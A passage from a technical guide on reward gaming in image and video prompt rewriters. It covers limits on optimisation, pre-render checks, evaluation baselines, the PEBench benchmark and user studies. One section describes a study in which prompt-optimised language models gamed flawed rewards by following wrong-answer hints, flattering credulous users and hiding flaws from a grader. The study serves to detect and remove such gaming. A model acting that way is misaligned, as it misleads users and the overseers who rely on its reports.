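| Warning sign | Check | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but scorers outside it stay flat or fall | Have people compare a sample of images with those from plain requests | The outside scorers measure something these users don't need |
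| Attractiveness rises and faithfulness falls | Report the two separately, and ask raters about each | The requests are loose and users welcome the added style |
| Prompts for unrelated requests have similar endings | Add the commonest endings to every request by rule, and compare the scores | The endings suit this generator, in which case the rule is cheaper |
| Images for unrelated requests share one look | View images from many requests side by side | The developer chose a house style |
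| Prompts keep getting longer | Remove the added details and see whether faithfulness changes | The generator was trained on long captions |
| Rewrites omit or alter something in the request | Compare the prompt with a list of the requested facts before rendering | A safety rule required the change |
| The winning prompt scores lower on a second try | Render it again with new noise, and report the new score | Some drop is normal after any selection |
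| An overall grade rises much more than its separate parts | Compare the gap with the gap for plain requests | The judge gives the parts unequal weight |
| Many images receive perfect scores | Have a person inspect some of them, especially counts and lettering | The requests are easy |

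## Restraining the optimisation

Warning signs appear only once something has started to go wrong. A developer can also build limits into the system from the start, beginning with the prompt writer.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

A KL penalty makes it costly for training to raise the probability of a prompt far above its starting value. Promptist subtracts it from the reward $R$:

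$$R_{\text{total}}=R-\eta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p\mid p_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid p_0)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the imitation model it started from, and $\eta$ is 0.2. If training makes a prompt ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.2 × log 10, or 0.46. That is more than the 0.36 by which Promptist's prompts beat plain requests on DiffusionDB, so only a large gain in reward offsets it.

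How well this protects users depends on which prompts the scorer overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, which could be five prompts for one request.

| Prompt | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
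| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare prompts, and scorer B overrates the commonest one. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\eta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For these numbers, the averages are:

| Penalty strength $\eta$ | Scorer A's score | True quality with A | Scorer B's score | True quality with B |
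|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

With scorer A, the stronger penalty keeps the overrated prompts uncommon and true quality doubles, but under the weaker penalty those prompts come to dominate. With scorer B, training lowers true quality at either strength, because the bad prompt was already common and making it more common incurs only a small penalty.

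Promptist's repetitive endings probably resemble the second case, since the human prompts it was trained to imitate were full of style words. If the imitation model already added an ending half the time, the penalty for adding it every time would be only 0.14.

Wahi also gives a guarantee that holds wherever the scorer's errors lie. If those errors span a range of width $M$, training to a KL distance $D$ can increase the average overestimate by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. For $M=1$, the limit is 0.1 at a distance of 0.02. At 1.84, the distance for choosing the best of 16 prompts, the limit is 0.96, barely below the increase of 1 that the error range already allows.

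The penalty also suppresses good prompts that the starting model rarely writes. *GARDO* (2025), which is about training generators, reports that KL penalties reduce gaming but often slow learning and discourage exploration of new, high-scoring images.

### Limiting length

Hao and colleagues chose Promptist's maximum length at random between 15 and 75 tokens at each training step, to discourage long, misleading rewrites. With a fixed maximum of 75, the model could have added dozens of tokens to a one-word request every time.

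A length limit doesn't control how much the words change the picture. An artist's name takes only a few tokens but can change the whole picture, while a long description of the requested rabbit may change very little. A 75-token limit would also be a poor fit for current generators trained on long captions.

*Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) uses a penalty that adapts to the request, in a system whose image model writes its own expanded prompt:

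$$\text{penalty}=\alpha\,f(S)\,L$$

$L$ is the length of the prompt, $S$ is the score from the other rewards, $f$ rescales that score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $f$ leaves the score unchanged. A 200-token prompt then loses 0.18 if its image scores 0.9, but only 0.06 if its image scores 0.3. Difficult requests therefore get more room for detail. However, a request can score badly because the generator can't draw it at all, and the extra room may then be filled with padding.

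### Limits inside the reward

Promptist's reward caps the credit for relevance but not for attractiveness, which is easy to raise by adding style words. A developer worried about gaming could instead cap the credit for attractiveness, so that once an image is good enough, only greater relevance would raise the reward.

Adding a scorer helps most when it covers a known weakness of the others, as Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward did. But even a varied set of scorers can have shared blind spots, and Wahi warns that optimising repeatedly against the same set can expose them.

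A stricter approach sets a minimum for every scorer, not just for faithfulness as suggested earlier. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much adding scores together can hide differences between them. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four scorers: CLIP, HPS, ICT (which measures how well image and text match) and HP (a preference model). The table shows how often images from the trained generator beat or lost to images from the original one. The last row shows their own method, described below.

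| Training | Better on HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS only | 88.3% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Sum of four scorers, equal weights | 83.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Pareto-guided method | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If an image had an independent 50% chance of scoring better on each of the four scorers, it would score better on all four 6.25% of the time. Training on HPS alone produced images that won 88% of comparisons on HPS, but the share that scored better on all four barely exceeded this chance level.

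The joint test also rejects many good images. In Ba and colleagues' test, CLIP agreed with human preferences 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88% each. If their errors were independent, all four would score the better image higher only 34% of the time, while ICT and HP alone would both do so 77% of the time. So it makes sense to set minimums only on reliable scorers, and to allow small drops that could be noise. The accuracy of ICT and HP may be somewhat overstated, though, because members of the same team developed both scorers and one of the two test collections.

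### Requests with different ceilings

Another problem with a fixed threshold is that some requests can't score as highly as others. A preference model may never score a faithful picture of a plain grey wall as highly as one of a sunlit village. If the reward keeps rising with the score, the only way to raise the wall's score may be to add flowers that the user didn't request.

Ba and colleagues measured such differences by generating 50 images for each of 20 prompts, and found that the range of scores varied between prompts. They argue that many methods cause gaming by using one target $C$ for every request:

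$$L=C-\sum_k w_k R_k$$

For some requests, training pushes past the point where real improvement ends, because the loss keeps falling as the score rises, even above the highest score a good image can get. Any plain maximisation does the same. The target $C$ is higher than that score for these requests, but it isn't the cause, since $C$ is a constant and changing it doesn't change which image gives the lowest loss.

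One method estimates a separate ceiling for each request. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per request, and the program keeps those that no other image beats. One image beats another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The kept images form the Pareto front. Training then pushes new images towards the front if they score below it. The method also removes scorers that cause visible damage, and later uses the remaining ones to search for images beyond the original front.

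Using the request-specific ceilings made little difference by itself. The best fixed weighting produced images that were better on both ICT and HP in 29.5% of cases, and two methods that used the ceilings but were simpler than the full method reached 28.3% and 29.8%. The full method reached 48.0%. Ten annotators preferred its images to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons, but to those of a generator trained on HP alone in only 61%, so choosing a good scorer may explain a large part of the benefit.

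These experiments trained a generator. For a prompt writer, a developer could adapt the idea by giving no credit above the request's estimated ceiling $c(p_0)$:

$$R'=\min\left(R,\;c(p_0)\right)$$

GRPO still needs a ceiling even though it compares prompts within one request, because training rewards the highest-scoring prompt in a group even after the group has reached its ceiling. The estimated ceiling can be too high if the highest of the 50 scores belongs to an overrated image. If all 50 images came from poor prompts, the ceiling would be too low and would block real improvement.

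### Checking the text before rendering

A developer can reject many bad prompts before generating any images. The check that needs the least computation is a fixed rule, such as requiring every number, name and quoted word in the request to appear in the rewrite. Such rules are predictable but literal, so a simple one would reject "a trio of cats" when the user asked for "three cats". A language model can then compare the meaning of the request and the rewrite.

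This check would often find problems. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to rewrite 500 video requests, 8.6% of the prompts were imprecise, 2.4% were unsafe, and in 2.6% of cases it refused to write one. GPT-4o also judged the results, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. In VPO, a prompt must pass the text check before rendering, whereas WanPE uses a text check as the reward.

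*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of RATTPO, reports how often rewritten prompts depart from the request. A language model checked them for changes in style, objects, attributes, counts and relations. On 64 requests from the DSG experiment, it found each kind of change in 7.8% to 15.6% of Promptist's prompts and in none of RATTPO's. With so few requests, RATTPO's true rate could still be nearly 5%.

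A prompt can also have zero drift and still add details the user didn't request. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, "A car drives on a road" became a classic cream-coloured car in the Mediterranean countryside, with olive trees and lavender fields. This contradicts nothing in the request, but some users would still object. A developer has to decide whether to check only for contradictions or also for unrequested additions.

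A text check also can't predict what a prompt will do. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that improves written instructions for language models, mainly for reviewing contracts. Each proposed change is checked against fixed rules, then reviewed by a language model that can't overrule them, and finally given a full test. Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both text checks but made performance worse. One cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

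### Keeping the rewrite from the image judge

Scoring the output against the original request isn't enough if the judge also has access to the rewritten prompt. A phrase such as "exactly three cats, clearly visible" might lead it to count an unclear shape as the third cat.

Wording can sway language models used as judges. In Wahi's system, one change framed every explanation in terms that the judge tended to pass. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects.

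The text check has to read the rewrite, so it should be a separate call with its own instructions. Even then, wording from the rewrite can reach the image judge as text in the picture. For example, the rewrite could include a sign that reads "three cats", and an unreliable judge might accept the sign in place of the animals.

### Falling back to the original

Some rewrites will give worse images than the plain request, however good the checks are, so the system needs a fallback. One example is TARA's repair gate, which accepts a change only if it raises the score. Wahi uses a looser rule that keeps a change if the pass rate does not fall.

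Noise in the scores weakens both rules. Suppose the scores of individual images from one prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the system compares average scores over three images per prompt, with independent noise. The table shows how often it would accept the new prompt.

| True difference | Accept if higher | Accept if higher by at least $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worse by $0.5\sigma$ | 27% | 3% |
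| Equal | 50% | 11% |
| Better by $\sigma$ | 89% | 50% |

Requiring a margin blocks most harmful changes but also discards half of the substantial improvements. This trade-off may suit a product where users mainly want their request left intact. A margin doesn't help if the scorer consistently overrates the new style.

A prompt writer can also learn when to leave a prompt alone. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the model can choose a "keep" action instead of writing another revision. The reward favours keeping the prompt when the expected improvement is below a set threshold, which avoids unnecessary rendering. VPO seems to have learned something similar without a "keep" action. Cheng and colleagues ran it on its own output up to three more times, and the video score stayed between 4.15 and 4.18.

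### Stopping early

None of these limits shows when training has gone on too long. A developer can find out by setting aside some requests and a scorer that training doesn't use, testing the model on them at regular intervals, and keeping the version that scores best. Hao and colleagues instead used the final version of Promptist without comparing it with earlier ones, which avoids picking a version that scored well by luck but doesn't protect against overtraining.

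Testing on the new requests shows whether the writer has only learned wording that suits its training requests. Neither new requests nor new noise can expose a bias in the scorer, so the held-out scorer is needed too.

Kim and colleagues tested RATTPO's final prompts with a second question-answering model. The DSG score rose by 0.175 with the model used in the search and by 0.131, about three quarters as much, with the second. But both models answer DSG's questions, so neither score would reflect a fact that the questions leave out.

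Small held-out sets are of little use for judging whether an improvement is general. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which is reasonable evidence of a general improvement. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

Average scores can also barely change when a problem starts. In one of Ba and colleagues' training runs, human experts first saw damage caused by HPS at step 200. For the request they tracked, the average HPS score had only fallen from 0.256 to 0.253 since step 100. A measure of change in the spread of scores did jump, but it jumped for all four scorers at once, so it couldn't be used to identify the cause.

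GPT-4o therefore inspected the images every 100 steps, using examples of the damage that each scorer typically causes. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. When it found damage at step 200, the system removed HPS and went back to the version from step 100. The system did the same with CLIP at step 600.

When the generator is frozen and only the prompt writer is trained, inspection should focus on facts lost from the request and styles repeated across outputs. If training stops based on the inspector's verdicts, those verdicts become part of the selection, so the final test needs requests and judges that had no role in that decision.

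### Reading the prompts

An advantage of prompts over model weights is that people can read them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Biddulph and Carroll, tests whether this helps expose reward gaming in language models. The study uses GEPA, a method that improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. One model does the task using the current instructions. A second model reads the examples, answers and rewards, then proposes better instructions, and GEPA keeps the best versions.

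The researchers built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

| Task | What the reward encouraged |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Conversations with users who hold false beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, and correcting the sceptical ones |
| Chains of linked words, with a critique of the model's own work | Hiding flaws from the grader, who reads the critique |

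When GEPA's instructions caused frequent gaming, they usually described the strategy openly. In the second task, for example, they told the model to look for signs of trust or scepticism in the user's history and answer accordingly. Models trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning gamed the reward at similar rates, but their written reasoning mentioned it less consistently.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described gaming the reward. The flawed reward generally fell, while performance on the intended task improved. They could keep the useful instructions, whereas removing only the gaming behaviour from trained weights would be much harder.

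The study has several limits:

- In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.
- If a model already games the reward without being told to, the instructions may never mention it.
- Deleting the main description sometimes left phrases that still caused some gaming. An instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support users' false beliefs.
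- The researchers chose tasks in which a model can game the reward without reasoning about it, which puts the reinforcement-learning models at a disadvantage in this comparison.

The results apply most directly to a prompt writer that follows one written instruction for all requests. If an optimised instruction includes a rule to end every prompt with "digital painting", a developer can see the rule and delete it. RATTPO's hints are similar, because they are written descriptions of what seems to raise the score. In a trained prompt writer such as Promptist, the general strategy is in the weights, and a developer has to infer it from many finished prompts.

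Keeping prompts readable may also reduce performance somewhat. Kim and colleagues adapted GEPA to search for image prompts, without telling it what the scorer measured. It scored 1.084 on ImageReward, compared with 1.062 for the best paraphrase and 1.191 for RATTPO. On DSG, it scored 0.590, below the 0.617 for paraphrasing.

Reading an image prompt shows what the writer added or left out, such as an unrequested artist or a missing crown, but not why the resulting image scores well. The harmless-looking words "soft light" might raise the score because they improve the picture or because the scorer overrates hazy pictures. In the language-model tasks, the trick could be written in the instructions. With images, the flaw may lie in how the scorer responds to certain colours or textures that aren't described in the prompt.

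Because the prompt is made of separate phrases, a developer can test them one at a time. They can remove "soft light", render both versions with the same noise samples, and show the pairs to people and the scorer. If the score falls without the phrase but people see no loss of quality across many requests, the phrase is probably raising the score without improving the output.

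## Testing whether the outputs are better

A developer also has to judge the finished prompt writer as a whole. Developers can easily find some measure on which a new system does better, so they should choose the comparisons, test requests and evaluators before looking at any results. None of the test requests should have been used to build the system.

### What to compare it with

A weak baseline makes almost any method look good. These four baselines guard against different mistakes:

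| Baseline | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| The raw request | "It beats older prompt writers, so it helps users." Both may be worse than no rewriting. |
| One fixed ending added to every request | "It adapts to each request." The same few words might work equally well for all of them. |
| Plain paraphrases, with as many candidates as the method tries | "Our training or search caused the gain." Any fluent rewrite, or picking the best of many, might have the same effect. |
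| The raw request, rendered with as many noise samples as the method uses images | "Better wording caused the gain." The method may only have had more images to choose from. |

The first two mistakes are real risks. Several older prompt writers produced less accurate images than users' unedited requests did, and adding fixed endings to those requests matched or beat Promptist on the reward it was trained to maximise.

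Paraphrasing also achieved much of RATTPO's gain in the earlier comparison. In their revised account of RATTPO, Kim and colleagues scored every final prompt on ten new noise samples to remove the advantage of lucky noise. Paraphrasing still achieved 66% of RATTPO's gain on ImageReward and 81% on DSG.

The number of images can matter even more. In *ConceptMix++*, Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025) improved prompts over five rounds with feedback from GPT-4o, then rendered five images from each original prompt and five from each optimised one. The table covers prompts with five requirements, and an image passes only if GPT-4o finds that it meets all five.

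| Generator | Original, average image | Original, best of five | Optimised, average image | Optimised, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 29.2% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 76.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.6% | 48.3% | 35.6% | 67.8% |
| Playground v2.5 | 11.7% | 23.3% | 19.9% | 37.3% |

On all three generators, the best of five images from the original prompt did better than an average image from the optimised prompt. Stable Diffusion's pass rate triples from the first column to the last, but picking the best of five images gives more than half of that rise without optimising the prompt.

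The search had also used six images per prompt, so Gan and colleagues ran a stricter test that allowed each method five images in total. One method rendered the original prompt five times, and the other rendered it once, followed by four successive revisions once each. The revisions won at every level of difficulty on all three generators, so the new wording helped. However, the optimising model had received the exact questions that GPT-4o used for grading, which a prompt writer in a real product wouldn't have.

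Choosing the noise can raise scores by itself. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that picking promising noise samples for the generator FLUX raised ImageReward from 1.02 to 1.06 with the prompts unchanged. A fair test uses the same scorer to pick the best image for every method and a different evaluator to grade the chosen images. If the product will show users one image without selection, the test should skip selection too.

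### Which requests and generators to use

How much rewriting helps depends on what the test requests leave out. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* compares raw requests with rewrites by Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, on 13 benchmarks. Some requests only need more detail. Others imply something that the generator has to work out. For example, one generator drew a cherry tree in spring blossom when the request was for a cherry tree in winter. The score is the percentage of requirements that a judge finds in the image.

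| Generator | Detail missing, raw → rewritten | Content implied, raw → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 69.3 → 72.1 | 37.7 → 50.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.9 → 72.2 | 39.1 → 51.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 73.9 → 76.9 | 40.1 → 53.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 85.3 → 87.6 | 47.4 → 61.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 76.9 → 86.2 | 42.0 → 61.6 |

On four of the five generators, rewriting added two or three points when the request lacked detail, but 13 to 14 points when it implied content without stating it. A test with only one of these kinds of request would understate or overstate how much the prompt writer helps users. The test should include each kind about as often as users type it, and report the results for each kind separately.

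The experiment is otherwise a good model. It used the same random seed for the raw and rewritten versions of each request, and it estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a new set of requests at random from the test set, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average difference between the two versions each time. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the measured difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of requests.

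For a fixed number of images, testing more requests is usually better than generating more images per request. When Wu and colleagues tested VisualPrompter on over a thousand requests with five random seeds, the average scores barely changed from seed to seed.

Repeating the test on a second generator shows whether the prompts depend on the first one. Gan and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave DALL-E 3 about 85% of the gain from prompts optimised for DALL-E 3 itself. Transfer doesn't settle whether the prompts are gaming the scorer, though. Prompts can fail to transfer because generators work best with different kinds of text, and prompts that game the scorer can still transfer. For example, if the scorer overrates digital paintings, a prompt writer that adds "digital painting" can score well on every generator.

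### Using automatic evaluators

To check for that kind of bias, the developer needs a held-out evaluator. Gan and colleagues repeated their search with InternVL3-8B, an open model, as the guide and kept GPT-4o as the final grader. For Stable Diffusion and Playground, the pass rates were almost the same as when GPT-4o did both. For DALL-E 3, the pass rate was 38.6% instead of 41.9%, which removes about a quarter of the gain. The smaller model may have guided the search less well, or GPT-4o may have scored prompts higher when it had guided the search itself. TARA's lead over VisualPrompter also shrank when Liu and colleagues used four held-out judges.

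The held-out evaluator has to measure the same goal as the score used for optimisation. Kim and colleagues optimised prompts for individual people, using a scorer that predicts each person's taste. The score rose by 0.197 for the intended person but by only 0.021, on average, for nine others. The small rise for the others is not evidence of gaming the scorer, because each prompt was meant to suit one person.

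A developer should also check the judge. The judge in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 90% of its verdicts, close to the 93% agreement between GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests the cheaper judge can adequately replace the stronger ones. But all three could make the same mistakes, so a person should also label a sample of the answers.

Besides reporting faithfulness and appearance separately, a developer should report the share of requests that got worse, because the average can improve even when some users get worse images. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a prompt writer corrects two facts in each of 60 and loses one in each of the other 40. The average improves by 0.8 facts per request, but 40% of the requests produce a less faithful image.

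Variety needs its own measure. For $m$ images with CLIP vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$, the average distance between pairs is

$$V=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(u_i,u_j)\right)$$

The developer can calculate $V$ for several images of one request to show how much choice a user gets. The developer can also calculate it for images of unrelated requests, where a fall suggests that the prompt writer is giving everything the same look. Both values should be reported alongside those for images made from the raw requests. High variety is useful only if the images are also faithful to the requests, because images that ignore a request can vary widely.

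### Asking people to compare images

People's judgements are the best evidence about what people want, but the results depend on how the test is run. Each rater should see the original request and two images, placed left and right at random, without knowing which system made which. The rater should say which image matches the request better and, separately, which looks better. It helps to include "both good" and "both poor" as separate answers, so that developers can distinguish a tie between two excellent images from a tie between two failures.

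With more than two systems, raw win rates can mislead because a system that mostly faced weak opponents will win more often. Developers can correct for this with the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier for preference models, replacing an image's score with a strength $b_i$ for each system $i$.

With only two systems, the difference in strength follows directly from the win rate $w$:

$$b_i-b_j=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

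A win rate of 70% gives a difference of 0.85. With three or more systems, the pairs may not agree exactly, so the model looks for strengths that give each system the right total number of wins. Suppose people compare raw requests, paraphrases and a trained prompt writer, with 100 votes on each pair:

| Pair | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase beats raw request | 60 | 59 |
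| Trained writer beats paraphrase | 60 | 59 |
| Trained writer beats raw request | 66 | 67 |

Paraphrasing won exactly half of its 200 comparisons (60 against the raw request and 40 against the trained writer). With the average strength set to 0, it gets a strength of 0, and by symmetry the other two get $-s$ and $+s$. The trained writer won 126 times, so $s$ must satisfy

$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-s}}+\frac{100}{1+e^{-2s}}=126$$

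The solution is $s\approx0.36$. The strengths are therefore −0.36 for the raw request, 0 for paraphrasing and 0.36 for the trained writer.

A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. In their study with film professionals, Zhu and colleagues converted each system's strength into a predicted score against an average opponent, which was 61.9 for the largest WanPE and 49.6 for raw requests. These figures imply that WanPE would score about 62% directly against raw requests. The model describes each system with a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

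Detecting a small difference between two systems takes many votes. The table shows how many comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if no preference exists.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

These numbers assume independent comparisons and no ties. Ten people who vote on the same two images give ten opinions about one request, so it is better to spread the votes over many requests.

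### PEBench, a test that reads video prompts

In October 2026, Shao and colleagues introduced PEBench, a benchmark for grading written video prompts. It has 1,100 test cases in 12 languages, for videos of 2 to 30 seconds. The user supplies only text in 500 cases, adds a first frame in 300, and adds reference images or videos in the other 300, for example to specify a character's face. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests from combinations of genre, subject, scene, style and sound, and ten experts edited them and removed unsuitable ones. The requests therefore cover a realistic range but don't come from real users.

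For cases with pictures or videos, a model first lists the facts visible in them. GPT-5.4 then compares the finished prompt with the request and these facts on 24 criteria. For each one it records no problem, a minor problem or a major problem, and cites the evidence. The criteria form three groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the request | 9 | subjects, order of events, exact dialogue, text on screen |
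| Internal consistency | 6 | stable clothing, possible timings, sounds that match the action |
| Direction | 9 | division into shots, camera, transitions, lighting, sound design |

The number and seriousness of the problems determine a score out of 100 for each group. These are some of the results for text-only requests:

| Prompt writer | Fidelity | Consistency | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCMaPR, which checks and corrects its drafts | 87.9 | 95.1 | 49.2 |
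| WanPE, 397 billion parameters | 74.9 | 91.5 | 79.0 |
| LTX-2.5's own | 71.2 | 87.5 | 57.7 |
| MiniMax-H3's own | 67.3 | 94.5 | 76.7 |
| VPO | 62.8 | 95.1 | 33.1 |

Unedited requests scored 100 for fidelity and 33.6 for direction. The fidelity score is perfect because the grader is comparing the request with itself. Fidelity alone therefore can't measure how good a prompt writer is, since no rewrite could score higher than the unedited request.

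VPO's direction score was slightly lower than that of unedited requests, although people in an earlier study preferred its videos to those made from unedited requests. That study used an older generator, CogVideoX. The direction score rewards detailed plans with several shots, and such plans may help only generators that can follow them.

The longest prompts scored lower for direction than the shortest. Shao and colleagues sorted the prompts from MiniMax-H3's writer into four equal groups by length. For text-only requests, the shortest group averaged 395 tokens and scored 79.3, while the longest averaged 861 tokens and scored 74.1. The gap was 7.8 points for requests with a first frame and 10.1 for those with reference material. This doesn't prove that extra length lowers quality, because difficult requests may need longer prompts and also be harder to plan. In a separate analysis of text-only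 requests, the writer's direction score fell from 79.0 for requests that specified one shot to 73.5 for those with three or more.

### How well PEBench predicts people's judgements

Sixty experts compared pairs of prompts, and pairs of videos made from them, on the same three qualities. Shao and colleagues turned the votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model and compared these with PEBench's rankings using Spearman's correlation:

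$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Type of request | Systems ranked | Correlation for videos from Wan3.0 | Correlation for videos from MiniMax-H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| With a first frame | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
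| With reference material | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The text-only result is good evidence that PEBench can distinguish strong systems from weak ones. The 24 separate criteria seem to help, since a model that graded the same text-only prompts directly had a correlation with experts' rankings of between 0.46 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 to 0.96 for PEBench.

The perfect correlations are much weaker evidence, because they rest on only three or four entries, one of which is the unedited request. With three systems, a random ordering is correct one time in six, and swapping two neighbours would lower the correlation from 1.00 to 0.50. On direction, almost anyone would expect the unedited request to come last, and a coin toss would order the other two systems correctly half the time.

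Even the text-only correlation mostly reflects large differences between systems. The 11 entries range from old systems to current ones, with fidelity scores from 15 to 100. A developer usually wants to know whether this week's version is better than last week's, or which of four prompts for one request to reward, and the study tested neither. Each expert judged about 50 text-only pairs, and 11 systems form 55 possible pairings, so each pairing received at most about 55 votes. That is enough to detect only preferences of roughly two to one or stronger.

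PEBench also isn't independent of the systems it ranks, because the same four people share first authorship of both the benchmark and WanPE. WanPE came first for direction on text-only requests but well behind SCMaPR for fidelity, so the benchmark doesn't simply favour it. Still, the team's view of what makes a good video prompt probably shaped both projects.

It is also unclear what would happen if developers trained on the score. Shao and colleagues present PEBench as quick feedback for training, but they measured the correlations on systems that nobody had optimised against it. A prompt writer could learn to mention a lens, a transition and a light source in every shot, and get a high direction score for a plan that makes a dull video.

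WanPE's fidelity score was far higher from a grader that used WanPE's training criteria than from PEBench. This gives some reason for caution about training on PEBench, although the two tests used different requests, so optimisation may explain only part of the gap. Until someone repeats the expert comparison after such training, it is safer to use PEBench to find faults than as a reward.

### When users don't know about the rewriting

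In the tests above, raters judge finished outputs, but real users see an image, change their words and try again. Hidden prompt rewriting can make this harder, because the user doesn't know which words produced the image.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied this in an online experiment in December 2023. They showed each participant one of 15 target pictures, such as a woman with a shopping basket, and asked for the closest possible copy in at least ten attempts. The best-scoring fifth earned an extra $8 on top of the $4 payment. After exclusions, the sample was 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three systems:

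- DALL-E 2, which used the prompt as written
- DALL-E 3 with its standard setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompt
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone

Participants didn't know about the rewriting. To score each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target picture. A second measure, designed to match human perception more closely, gave consistent results.

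| System | Similarity to target, compared with DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, instructed not to rewrite | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, standard rewriting | +0.0069 |

The whole benefit of the better generator was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and standard rewriting removed 58% of it (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). When Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

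GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts in the group where it was told not to rewrite them, though usually by less. The experiment therefore compares heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and a system with no rewriting might have done better still.

Jahani and colleagues also tested how much people gain by adjusting their own prompts. They took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3, instructing it not to rewrite them. This produced about half of the DALL-E 3 group's improvement over the DALL-E 2 group. The other half came from the DALL-E 3 group's own prompts, which were 24% longer on average. Rewriting could have reduced the score by changing individual prompts or by making it harder for people to learn what worked, and the comparison between groups doesn't separate these effects.

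The task was unfavourable to a prompt writer because participants had an exact picture in mind, and almost any invented detail took them further from it. Users with looser requests may welcome the same details. The rewriting system also dates from 2023, and current prompt writers may stay closer to the user's request. The result applies best to designers, advertisers and others who know what they want before they start.

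*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives newer evidence on hidden changes, though the study was smaller and did not involve a prompt writer. In it, 48 people rated how satisfied they were with images for given prompts. For some images, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with an invented word. Replacing "raven" changed the picture only subtly, and people were significantly more likely to be satisfied with it than with a picture that had visibly lost its "leaves and flowers". That picture's average satisfaction rating was 2.6, compared with 4.6 for a different image made from an unaltered prompt.

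People may accept an image without noticing that a small part of the request is missing. A satisfaction survey alone would miss these omissions, so a developer still needs to check each requested detail. In a trial with real users, the developer could also assign some of them to a version that shows the rewritten prompt and lets them edit it, then count how many attempts each group needs to get an image they keep.
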